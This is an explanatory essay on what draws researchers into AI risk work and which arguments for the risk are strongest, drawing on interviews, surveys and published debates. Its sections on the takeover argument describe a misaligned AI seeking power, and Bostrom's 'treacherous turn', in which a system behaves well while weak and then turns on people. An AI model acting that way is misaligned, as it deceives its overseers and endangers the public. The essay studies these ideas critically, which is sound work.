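# Why Researchers Work on AI Risk, and Which Arguments for It Are Strongest

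## The difference between a motive and a reason

AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Researchers study how to train AI systems to do what their makers intend, how to work out what a system is computing internally, how to test systems for dangerous abilities, and what rules companies and governments should adopt. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the widest definition of the field, which includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased algorithm or a war. They also find that many people in the field use the term more narrowly, to mean the study of catastrophic risks from future systems.

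Some researchers chose this work because they think AI could bring about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future or of that future's value. Outsiders tend to ask what convinced them and whether it should convince anyone else, which are separate questions. Someone can be right or wrong about the danger whether the argument that led them to join the field was weak or good.

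### What the worry is about

In this debate, a threat model is a specific, step-by-step account of how AI leads to a catastrophe. Most threat models concern takeover, misuse or structural risk.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. According to the takeover argument, misaligned systems will gain power over humanity and keep it, because resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal (a claim known as instrumental convergence). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international team of experts, uses the broader term "loss of control" for when AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

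Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, such as by attacking a power grid or developing a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as a user instructing the AI to do harm against the developer's intent. That definition suits a company deciding what to guard against, but it leaves out cases where a developer, or a government that has power over one, uses the developer's own system to harm other people.

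Structural risk is harm that comes from competition, institutions or gradual dependence on AI, with no single system or person to blame. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, compare it to the role railways may have played in the origins of the First World War. On one account, interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. They suggest that asking how a slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the avalanche. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies this idea to an existential catastrophe in which incremental AI development erodes human influence over society, without any sudden leap or hostile machine.

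Real cases combine these. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, so the crash was not the simple failure of machine vision it first appeared to be. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad next to competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

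The evidence is also stronger for some dangers than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on work published before December 2025, found robust evidence of some harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For dangers that depend on future abilities, it had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Where there is little direct evidence, conclusions depend heavily on the quality of the arguments, and people on both sides start to look at who is making them and why.

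### What moves a person and what supports a claim

Philosophers of action commonly distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" doing something. A motivating reason is a consideration that the person took to favour the act and acted on. *Reasons for Action*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to have one, but the government may introduce it because certain ministers own stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks and stand to profit. A voter who finds out about the stock learns something about the government, but the tax's effect on children's health stays the same.

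The explanation for an action can also differ from the person's reason for it. Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened. He sees the infidelity as his reason, but the killing is explained by his belief in it, which he holds because of Iago. Similarly, a researcher may sincerely cite an argument about superintelligent machines when a persuasive friend or a well-timed job offer explains much of the decision. A motivating argument is one that caused someone to start or continue working on AI risk, and the person's own account is good but fallible evidence of which argument that was. A strong argument has well-supported premises, steps that follow, and answers to the known objections, regardless of whom it motivates.

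Twentieth-century philosophers of science drew a similar line between the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which people test and defend it. Karl Popper held that how an idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is irrelevant to the logical analysis of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes some later accounts that add a stage called pursuit between having an idea and validating it, in which people develop the idea before it is established. A good deal of research on AI risk is at this stage. It can make sense for researchers to spend years on a threat model they think is probably false if it would matter enough were it true.

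Rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. A dream gave the chemist Kekulé the idea that benzene molecules are ring-shaped, and later experiments proved him right. If half the field first worried about AI after reading science fiction, that would not make the worry false.

Still, a belief's origin is sometimes evidence about whether it is true, and Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains when. If a reliable process produced the belief, such as looking at a cat from two metres away in daylight, its origin is a reason to think it true. The origin is a reason to think it false only if the process is anti-reliable, meaning that it produces falsehoods much more often than truths, and such processes are rare. Wishful thinking and magic eight-balls are merely unreliable. Klement remarks that an eight-ball is right half the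 time, which is correct over many yes-or-no questions but could mislead about any one of them. If the ball comes up yes when someone asks whether AI will wipe out humanity this century, the chance that this answer is right is the same as the chance of extinction before anyone shook the ball. So a person who discovers that a conviction came from a worthless source should return to the probability that the remaining evidence supports, which could be high or very low.

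Klement identifies another case where the origin of a belief matters: people sometimes treat the fact that others hold a belief as evidence that it is true. For example, someone might argue that so many capable researchers take AI risk seriously that they must have seen something real. This argument works only if the best explanation of the researchers' belief is that it is true. A better rival explanation, such as pressure to conform, defeats the argument without showing that the belief is false. The inference from "most AI researchers shrug this off" to "there is nothing in it" has the same weakness, since perhaps they never read the arguments.

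*The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing also did much to spread the takeover argument, says that how much a belief's origins matter depends on what other evidence is available. Chemists have so much experimental evidence about benzene that Kekulé's dream no longer matters. Where such clear evidence is missing, Yudkowsky advises paying attention to sources, but giving technical arguments priority over speculation about motives. Nobody has evidence that clear for or against an AI takeover, so by this standard the origins of people's views on it still matter somewhat.

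### Four meanings of "strongest"

Even if everyone agreed to leave motives aside and rank the arguments, they would still misunderstand each other, because "the strongest argument" has at least four meanings in this debate.

Some people use "strongest" to mean most likely to be sound. An argument is sound, in the logical sense Klement uses, when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. This standard favours modest conclusions. "AI could do serious damage" is easier to defend than "AI will kill everyone" because it is a weaker claim.

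Others mean the argument that describes the most likely catastrophe, so they are ranking events. The two rankings can differ. A careful analyst might establish that one disaster has about a one per cent chance of happening, while a disaster five times as likely has no tidy argument behind it because it would involve a dozen institutions at once.

A recruiter or campaigner may use "strongest" to mean most persuasive, and persuasiveness depends on the audience. In the classic illustration of AI takeover, a factory owner tells a superintelligent machine to maximise paperclip production, and the machine seizes the world's resources to make paperclips. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to the effective altruism community (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), noted that the writing behind such stories was the main published case for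 existential accidents with AI. Yet many AI researchers who encountered shortened versions of the concern were not persuaded.

Finally, the argument most useful for choosing what to work on has to show something a particular person could do that would change the outcome.

Garfinkel's talk contains an argument that does well on soundness and badly on usefulness. The argument is that effects on future generations matter most, technology will make the future very different from the present, and AI is likely to bring about especially large changes, so working on AI is a good way to influence the future. Garfinkel accepted much of this but denied that the conclusion follows. An Englishman in 1780 might have correctly foreseen that industry would transform the world, but it is hard to say what he could have done about it that would have had a lasting and foreseeable good effect today. He lacked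 leverage, meaning an outcome that could go either way, that he could affect, and that would then last. Without its conclusion, the argument is among the safest in the literature, but it is close to the worst as career advice, because someone who accepts all of it still doesn't know what to do, or whether there is anything to do.

Garfinkel found the published arguments for existential accidents far from decisive, but he was still fairly optimistic about AI safety and governance as areas to work in. He saw at least plausible ways to help, saw no other cause that offered high assurance of a long-term effect, and roughly estimated in 2018 that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on these problems with the very long term in view. The case for joining such a small field weakens as the field grows, even if the danger stays the same.

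Usefulness also depends on who is choosing. Even if gradual disempowerment were the most likely catastrophe, knowing that would give an engineer at an AI company little guidance. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their plan because, they say, each one often needs its own approach and many require new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to supply. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take the same feature as a reason to bring in social scientists and historians, who already study how wars and other disasters happen without anyone wanting them.

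### A researcher who changes her reasons

A hypothetical physicist reads a story in which a single AI system quickly leaps far ahead of every other system and every human, pursues a badly specified goal, and takes over. She finds it convincing, leaves physics and joins an AI safety group. Some years later she decides that the leap is unlikely. Her doubts resemble Garfinkel's in 2018. Garfinkel found it unclear why one system should jump so far so fast, and argued that developers usually shape a system's behaviour while its abilities grow, whereas in the story they give a goal to a finished superintelligence. She stays in the field, but now says that she works on AI risk because AI could help someone build a biological weapon.

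The sudden-takeover story was her motivating argument for joining, even though it later failed. Philosophers would dispute whether she had a good reason to join. In a stock example, a man orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol that looks just like one. Some say he has a reason to drink it, given what he reasonably believes; others say he has none, because it is petrol. Both camps can agree that her decision was sensible on the evidence she had, but that would not make the story more likely to be true.

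Her change of reasons is very little evidence about the risk itself. A critic may be right that she is rationalising, but the chance that somebody uses AI to make a pathogen does not depend on her state of mind. Her staying is also weak support for a defender who says that the case for concern has survived the loss of its original argument. She would probably have stayed even if the misuse argument were poor, because she has colleagues, a salary and years of specialised skill, and would quite possibly find the argument convincing anyway.

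Her estimate of the danger is more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she began with a 10 per cent chance of sudden takeover and a 2 per cent chance of a misuse catastrophe. If, for simplicity, she treats these as mutually exclusive and ignores every other route, her total is 12 per cent. If she then cuts takeover to 1 per cent and learns nothing new about misuse, the total falls to 3 per cent, which may still be ample reason to keep working on the problem. If she still says 12 per cent, she must have raised her estimate for misuse from 2 to 11 per cent, and she should be able to say what evidence led her to do so. She might also shift some of the lost probability to slower forms of takeover, which do not need the sudden leap, but she should be able to give evidence for that too. Similarly, a sceptic who once dismissed the danger because machines would never hold a conversation,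 and who now dismisses it just as confidently on some other ground, should be able to say what evidence supports that confidence.

In his essay, Yudkowsky offers a rule of thumb for people in her position: they should be extremely suspicious if they still believe the early suggestions of a source they later rejected. If the people who told her about the sudden leap also told her that AI was the most important problem in the world, she should examine that second claim afresh. She should not assume it is false, because a source's being wrong once doesn't make its other claims false. Garfinkel called the same pattern in a whole community "justification drift" and treated it as a warning sign that calls for extra self-criticism.

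A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion or choice of work. Her belief in a sudden leap turned out not to be a crux for whether she stays in the field, but it may well be one for what she should do there. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misalignment and misuse are both severe dangers, and that there is a tradeoff between them, because an AI system aligned with human goals can itself create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise that risk, though alignment methods that avoid the problem are possible in principle. To guard against misuse of aligned systems, they emphasize robustness, control methods (safeguards meant to limit harm even from a misaligned system) and especially good governance. If she continues the project she started because of the takeover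 story, and has never checked whether it raises the risk of misuse, then the misuse argument is the reason she gives for staying but has had no effect on her research.

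## What researchers say drew them into the field

In January 2020 Buck Shlegeris gave a talk to the effective altruism club at Stanford University. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group Yudkowsky co-founded, which did much to develop the takeover argument. He told the students he would explain what had persuaded him to do this work, and that this might differ from what ought to persuade them.

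Shlegeris came across AI risk online at about 15. A short argument persuaded him: powerful AI would make the world very different, nobody knows how to give it the right goals, and almost any goal would lead it to kill everyone, so some people should probably research the problem. His understanding went no deeper until a few years before the talk, when he was already heavily involved in the AI safety community.

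By 2020 he thought this argument was suggestive but full of gaps. For example, it contained no dates. If advanced AI were 500 years away and some other upheaval were due in 20, nobody should be working on AI safety yet, and nothing he had accepted at 15 ruled that out. He advised people to write down every step between the premises and their own job, with question marks where they lack a justification.

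### Five cruxes and a reply

Shlegeris's own list had five steps. The first was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the kinds of thinking humans do, would be a big deal if it appeared in a world like this one. By "big deal" he meant that making concrete plans for the time after it would be pointless. His main doubt was about price, because AGI would change little if an hour of human-level thinking cost $500,000, but a great deal if it cost $10. He was about 95 per cent confident in this step, assuming AGI was cheap.

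The second step was that AGI could plausibly arrive within 50 years, and before anything as disruptive, such as an engineered pandemic. One of Shlegeris's estimates used Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events that have not happened yet. It starts by treating every possible yearly success rate as equally likely. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). After sixty years of failed attempts, the chance is 1 in 62 for the next year and 45 per cent for the next fifty, though Shlegeris said around 40. He was more impressed by how many more talented young people were going into AI than ten years before. He put the probability of the whole step at 60 per cent.

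He gave the third step, that research done in advance can help, a probability of 70 per cent, though he called it "kind of sketchy". People tend to fix problems that would obviously kill them, so nobody needs to campaign for enough food on a spaceship to Mars. He also struggled to name anyone who had usefully solved a technical problem 20 years early. In favour of the step, he pointed to simpler versions of the problem that are still unsolved. He didn't know how to use even an infinitely fast computer safely to develop a drug, and real machine learning systems should be harder to handle. Engineers also find it much easier to build security into software from the start than to add it at the end.

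The fourth step was that developers would use a good solution if they had one, which he also put at 70 per cent. He expected them to use it if it added only a tenth to the cost, but he thought it more likely that the safe system would take three years longer to build, and that case worried him. The last step, which he put at 50 per cent, was that his own research was the useful kind.

Multiplying the five numbers (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.50) gives about 14 per cent, though this is rough because Shlegeris regarded the third as more of a weighting than a probability. A 14 per cent chance of helping with a problem this large could easily justify a career, but he noted afterwards that the figure was somewhat lower than his actual enthusiasm for his work. Either the list left out something that motivated him, or he was more enthusiastic than his reasons justified.

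Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, replied that he valued safety research partly because it trains people who can work on the problem once there is better evidence about what powerful AI looks like. It also earns safety researchers credibility with the developers who would have to adopt their solutions, and it can clarify which systems are too risky to deploy. These benefits don't require today's research to solve the technical problem, so Shah said that, of the steps in Shlegeris's argument, only the first two would change his mind if they proved false. Shlegeris's estimates imply a 57 per cent chance that both are true, although Shah's reasons also depend on uncertain steps of their own. Shlegeris had mentioned building up the field in his talk, but listed it among the "lame" reasons.

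Shlegeris and Shah agreed on a good deal and could have worked together for years without noticing that their reasons differed. But if someone proved that early alignment research never carries over to later systems, much of Shlegeris's case would collapse, while most of Shah's would survive. Another commenter questioned whether such research does carry over, having found no real system for which extensive abstract reasoning beforehand had been essential to safety.

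### Seventeen interviews

Shlegeris and Shah volunteered their reasons. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean, a communications specialist at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He chose them for their variety of opinion and background, their seniority, and how easy they were to reach. He asked whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how that was most likely to happen. The answers record what people believed at the time of the interview, which may not be what drew them into the field.

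Seven of the 17 accepted the takeover story to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. McLean did not raise every topic with everyone, so both figures are minimums, and the other eight should not be counted for either side.

Several people worried more about structural risk. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1 per cent and the chance of AI locking in extreme inequality at around 5 per cent. She argued that once machines outdo people at everything, human labour may no longer limit how poor the average person can get. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems embedded in banking and law would fail to follow social and legal rules. People would then stop trusting those institutions, as depositors do in a bank run, and the economy might never recover. Four respondents leaned towards the view that events would be too complicated for any simple story. Holly Elmore was not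 very interested in which story was most likely, and would assume that AI could cause a catastrophe unless someone could show her why it couldn't.

Nine of the 17 thought the field relied too heavily on certain theoretical arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* sets out the takeover argument. One of the nine, Alex Turner, read the book in 2017 during a PhD in artificial intelligence. It convinced him that AI safety was a big problem, and he entered the field, changing both his research topic and his supervisor. By the time McLean interviewed him, he thought many assumptions behind the takeover story no longer held. Language models usually work out what a brief request means, whereas the story had led people to expect an AI that would take every request literally, like a genie. Turner still thought AI could take over,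 but because a human had told it to.

McLean's sample has a large gap because nobody he approached at MIRI was available. Many of his respondents criticised the organisation, and its staff would probably have raised the count for takeover. There is also a selection effect, because everyone McLean approached already took AI at least somewhat seriously as an existential risk. The interviews therefore show how much people who take the risk seriously disagree about how disaster would happen, but they leave out anyone who heard the same arguments and was not persuaded.

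### Bengio's change of direction

Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists whose work on neural networks led to modern AI, turned to AI risk late in his career. The fullest of his several explanations is *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He had read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood its argument about misalignment, but he went on working as before because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away.

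When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was more and more impressed, and came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. Over the winter and spring of 2023 he grew more concerned, signed an open letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, and read more about safety. He concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also wrote that he could not ignore his feelings for his 20-month-old grandchild.

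By 2025, Bengio's explanation centred on his family. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he said that he had known some of the arguments but had not taken them seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He said the emotion that changed his course was "love, not fear". He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he wanted his children to have a future and a democracy to live in, and that even a 1 per cent chance of something going really badly was unacceptable. When he introduced himself on the podcast Silicon Valley Girl (2026), he said he had realised in 2023 that AI was on a course that could endanger humanity and democracy.

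These versions are compatible, but they give different weights to evidence and feeling, and the dates help clarify the role of each. Bengio had known Russell's argument since about 2019, and his grandchild was born around the end of 2021, roughly a year before ChatGPT. Neither the argument nor the birth was enough to change his work. He changed it only after he came to believe that the danger fell within the child's lifetime. Most likely, ChatGPT convinced him of this and his family made him act on it.

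That premise concerns only how soon powerful AI will come. ChatGPT's fluency gave Bengio much less evidence about whether such a system would turn on people, and his love for his grandchild gave him none. Feelings can still affect how carefully someone examines an argument. Bengio wrote that researchers find it painful to think their work may be destructive, and that they look for comfort in reassuring arguments. He said he had been "looking the other way" himself. His account is therefore also evidence of how some sceptics think, though not of whether they are wrong. He added that biases probably still affect his thinking.

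### Friends, groups and careers

The largest collections of accounts of how people entered the field come from a funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports on the funder's 2020 survey of 217 people, most of whom were doing or considering longtermist work, which aims to improve the very long-run future and need not involve AI. When respondents named the few things that had most increased the good they expected to do, about 40 per cent of the credit went to organisations, about 30 per cent to people they had dealt with directly, and about 15 per cent to books, articles and other content. Seventy-nine respondents first encountered the ideas partly through someone they knew.

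The funder asked again in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), an essay by one of its grantmakers, gives results for 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They listed, without prompting, the four biggest influences on their careers.

| Influence | Share naming it in their top four |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation | 20% |
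| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |

Bostrom's arguments may have moved more than 4 per cent of these people. University groups pass on arguments as well as offering company, and a student who reads *Superintelligence* with a group may credit the group. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, got the book from someone in his first week at university. He could truthfully name the book, the person who gave it to him or the university as the start of his career.

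Both surveys may also be biased in the funder's favour. It ran them partly to evaluate its own grants, and in 2023, 60 per cent of respondents named a programme or organisation that its field-building team was funding. Respondents who hoped for further support had some reason to give its grantees generous credit. Rose warns that the 2020 data consist mainly of success stories, since anyone the community had driven away entirely would not have been in the sample.

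In the individual stories in the 2026 essay, a mix of arguments and personal connections drew researchers into the field. The AI model Claude summarised the stories and the grantmaker edited them lightly, so the wording is not the researchers' own. One researcher, Adam, had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening but assumed it would not come in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined an AI safety reading group, liked the people and made most of his close friends there. As language models improved, he became more convinced that the problem was urgent. Another, Max, went to the San Francisco area expecting to stay three days, met someone who offered him a job teaching at a machine learning course, and stayed for six weeks. The job led to an internship.

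Some people join the field because the problem itself interests them. John Wentworth developed an interest in the nature of agency over five years as a data scientist, at first with no thought of AI safety, and later got a grant to pursue it as safety research. Shlegeris said that when he compares possible projects, he gives two or three times as much weight to the ones he really enjoys. Elmore was more critical of this sort of motive, telling McLean that people in the field had talked themselves into believing that the work they found fun was the best way to save the world.

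Shlegeris was just as frank about deferring to others. On technical questions he mostly relied on the judgement of Nate Soares, who ran MIRI. When a student asked why he had chosen MIRI over working with Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, he said he had counted the people much smarter than he was, and MIRI had two to Christiano's one. His skills also suited MIRI better, which was why he stayed even after moving towards Christiano's views in many ways. His fifth crux, that his research was the good kind, therefore rested largely on other people's judgement.

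Career prospects must matter as well, though the evidence is indirect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A place at MATS is therefore worth having even for someone who is unsure about the danger. Salaries probably draw some people too, but the funder's published list of common influences includes only organisations, programmes and writers, so we can't tell from it how many.

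### How far to trust the accounts

Even honest people can be wrong about why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, as an onlooker might. Such explanations tend to be right when the real cause was both noticeable and plausible.

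People would readily notice an argument about human extinction and find it a plausible reason for their choice of career, so researchers probably overstate the influence of arguments and understate that of chance events, such as meeting someone at a dinner. The comparison with choosing stockings has limits, since choosing a career takes far longer and people usually talk it over with others. The wording of the question also affects the answers. Shlegeris set out to explain his case and gave premises, whereas the funder asked about influences and heard mostly about groups, organisations and writers.

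Memory can also distort researchers' accounts of why they joined the field. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), had students estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to overstate the chances they had given to events they believed had happened. A researcher who joined the field on a hunch in 2015 may similarly remember having had a clear view of how AI would develop. Deference is also easy to miss in oneself, and Ole Jorgensen, another of McLean's interviewees, suspected that many people in the field defer without realising it.

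Second-hand accounts can be less reliable than researchers' own. In May 2023 a BBC headline reported that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he wrote that he had never said so to the BBC or anyone else.

Testimony is still good evidence about some things. Bengio's 2023 essay shows what he was willing to say within months of changing his mind, before retelling could reshape his account. Admissions that make the speaker look worse, such as Shlegeris's two-to-one count, deserve extra trust because people have little reason to invent them. A few detailed accounts are also enough to refute sweeping claims, such as the claim that everyone in the field works there because of the takeover story.

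A crux stated in advance is even more useful, because other people can check it against what the person later does. Shlegeris told the Stanford students that he would seriously rethink his life plans if he learned AGI could not arrive within 50 years. If he had learned that and carried on as before, his audience would have had good reason to doubt that timing was ever a crux for him.

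## How the arguments changed while the conclusion stayed

Readers can check published arguments in a similar way, without relying on anyone's memory. But people publish the arguments they expect to be able to defend, which may not be the ones that persuaded them. Publications are therefore good evidence of how the public case for worrying about AI changed, but only indirect evidence of why it changed.

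### What the sudden jump was for

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the most detailed early version of that case. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) identified three features of the book's argument: the danger comes from the alignment problem (the difficulty of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend), the system's abilities jump suddenly, and the likely result is an existential catastrophe. Adamczewski credited many of the essay's ideas to Garfinkel, so the two should not count as independent critics.

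Much of Bostrom's argument depends on a sudden jump in AI abilities. In his scenario, a single system gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of the world. If progress were gradual, its rivals would be too close behind for that. The jump also rules out solving alignment by trial and error. With gradual progress, developers would first meet misaligned goals in systems too weak to do much harm, and could learn from them. The argument also includes a "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned system behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. If abilities rose slowly, some earlier system would probably try the same deception and fail, which would warn people. Without the jump, misaligned AI could still cause disaster, but Bostrom's argument no longer shows that disaster is likely.

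Paul Christiano and Katja Grace still argued that misalignment was a risk, but without assuming a jump in AI capabilities. They argued that if misaligned systems spread through the economy before anyone solves alignment, human values will gradually stop shaping the future. Their argument depends on a gap between AIs and people, whereas Bostrom's scenario of a single winner requires a gap between the best AI and the next best. Adamczewski thought Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether to call the result existential. Other writers relied on neither a jump nor misalignment, and worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition eroding human values. Adamczewski judged that the harms they described are rarely existential in scale, and that they had generally developed their arguments in less detail than Bostrom had.

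The advice that more people should work on AI risk survived, but the predicted outcome became vaguer and often milder, as it should when an argument loses a premise. Rohin Shah, reviewing the essay, objected that misalignment might be hard to fix even if people noticed it early, because a slightly misaligned system could still be useful enough to keep running. But he wrote that he was motivated most by the simple argument that AI will have a large impact and it is worth trying to make that impact good. Garfinkel had found a similar argument hard to dispute, but thought it didn't show that people could do much to change the outcome.

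### Six arguments for one field

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, went to a conference on beneficial AI in 2019 and was struck by how much the attendees' reasons differed. He listed six arguments, roughly from most specific to most general, and someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

1. **Maximisers are dangerous.** A superintelligent system will act as if it is maximising some goal. Nobody can write down human values precisely, so the goal will be wrong, and the system will improve too quickly for anyone to correct it. Ngo called this the founding thesis of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.
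2. **Target loading.** Even if people knew exactly what they wanted, nobody knows how to build an agent that tries to do it. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, and humans ended up wanting other things.
3. **Prosaic alignment.** AI built without any breakthrough in understanding intelligence comes to dominate the economy. Companies that slow down to align their systems lose to those that don't, until nobody can correct the errors.
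4. **Human safety.** No person, and perhaps no institution, could hold absolute power for a very long time and keep values that lead somewhere good. An AI that faithfully carries out human wishes would not be enough.
5. **Misuse and vulnerabilities.** People use AI to invent weapons, attack infrastructure or make a dictatorship permanent, or they rely on it for huge projects without enough checks.
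6. **Large impacts.** In the weak version, AI will change the world at least as much as industrialisation did, so its direction is worth studying. In the strong version, humans control the world because of their intelligence and will lose that control to anything much more intelligent, unless someone finds a reliable way to prevent it.

Several arguments for a claim normally make it more probable, but Ngo thought their quality mattered far more than their number, because weak arguments are easy to invent. Garfinkel had used the term "justification drift" for when a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change. Ngo warned that this pattern is a sign of motivated cognition, meaning reasoning steered towards a conclusion people want to keep.

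Wei Dai, who took part in the early discussions, thought the warning unfair to the founders. He pointed to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's early proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The proposal already assumed that people's present judgement was unsafe to rely on, as the human safety argument does. Early writers, Dai included, also favoured a single dominant AI partly because they feared how competition between several would end, and that fear is much of the prosaic argument. His examples are better evidence than memory alone because the proposals exist in writing. They also imply that outsiders who rejected the best-known version of the case had not heard all the reasons that some of its proponents held.

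Ngo also passed on a reply to his warning from Beth Barnes, another researcher. She argued that before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people might have feared deliberate use, accidental detonation, a chain reaction much larger than expected, or political instability. Campaigners in the 1930s could have disagreed about all of these and still been right to worry. The comparison shows that people can have many different reasons for worrying about a real danger. It is weaker evidence that AI is such a danger, because Barnes chose a technology that everyone now knows to be dangerous, and people could have had similarly varied reasons for worrying about a false alarm. It also concerns people holding different reasons at the same time, whereas Ngo warned about reasons changing over time.

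Ngo later decided that he had divided the arguments badly. He merged the maximiser, target loading and prosaic arguments, along with the strong version of large impacts, into a single "second species" argument, and he stopped treating human safety as an AI safety problem. He set out the combined argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). It holds that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, and that these AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals that by default conflict with what people want. Humanity might then become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this the most succinct argument for AI risk, but says its logic is very far from airtight.

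Much of the apparent increase in arguments therefore came from how Ngo had counted them. But merging the arguments does not replace the jump as a reason to expect little time to respond. Someone can accept that AIs will become the more powerful species and still expect decades of warnings and repairs first.

### Who changed their minds

Ngo offered three explanations for the shift, and they can all be partly true.

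The arguments may have changed because new people joined the field. The old arguments may have drawn in recruits who then found fault with them and worked out their own, much as Alex Turner did after reading Bostrom. Ngo took this as weak evidence against the field's importance, since it suggests that the old arguments were worse than they had seemed. Another commenter suggested that plenty of people in 2010 already thought the main danger was bad people using AI, and that the field later widened to include them. These people had never relied on the takeover story, so their arrival does not count against it.

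The founders may also have changed their minds. Ngo rated this as weak evidence too, though it seems the stronger of the two, because founders know the original arguments well and have staked their reputations on them. Or perhaps only the emphasis changed, in which case the shift reflects how the field presented itself and has no bearing on the size of the risk.

In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a 2020 online question session, Garfinkel recalled a time when people in his community wondered whether to recommend machine learning PhDs, since powerful AI might arrive before the students graduated. He was confident that average views had since moved towards gradual progress, longer timelines and more varied worries. He doubted that new evidence explained the whole change, because people could have published many of the influential arguments for gradual progress a decade earlier, and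 some had. So people had made a mistake either in their earlier confidence or in their later doubt.

A colleague replied that he remembered no such mood and knew few people whose views had changed in a major way. He attributed the shift to a younger generation with machine learning backgrounds, who tended to agree with Christiano more than with MIRI. Shah answered that he, Christiano and Adam Gleave had in fact all come from other parts of computer science, and he suspected that they had all chosen machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. When informed colleagues disagree this much about the previous three years, dated documents are better evidence than memory.

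In one such document, a founder revised his argument. In 1998 Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a system slightly better than people at solving problems, which would redesign itself and quickly surpass them. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he wrote that he would now talk more generally about "capability gain", of which self-redesign was only one source. He cited how fast Go-playing programs had improved without anything he would call a seed AI. Because he had new evidence and stated it, this was a better sort of change than the kind Ngo warned about.

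The philosopher William MacAskill thought the wider shift was large, and said that many of the most prominent people no longer pushed Bostrom's arguments. The 2020 essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* disputes this by distinguishing fast progress from discontinuous progress. Guns improved through many small inventions, slowly at first and then much faster during the industrial revolution, without a sudden leap. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly, because a chain reaction does not occur until many pieces are in place. Christiano expected AI to be more like guns. He thought AI that could make the world economy grow by half in a year would come before AI that could double it, probably some years before. But he agreed with MIRI that progress would be explosive by the time AI reached human level, and disagreed mainly about the period before.

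MacAskill probably overstated the break, because part of the earlier argument did survive. But that part is about how fast AI capabilities rise, and the steps Adamczewski examined require the rise to be sudden. A fast but continuous rise would still produce rival systems and some failed deceptions, though people would have less time to respond to them.

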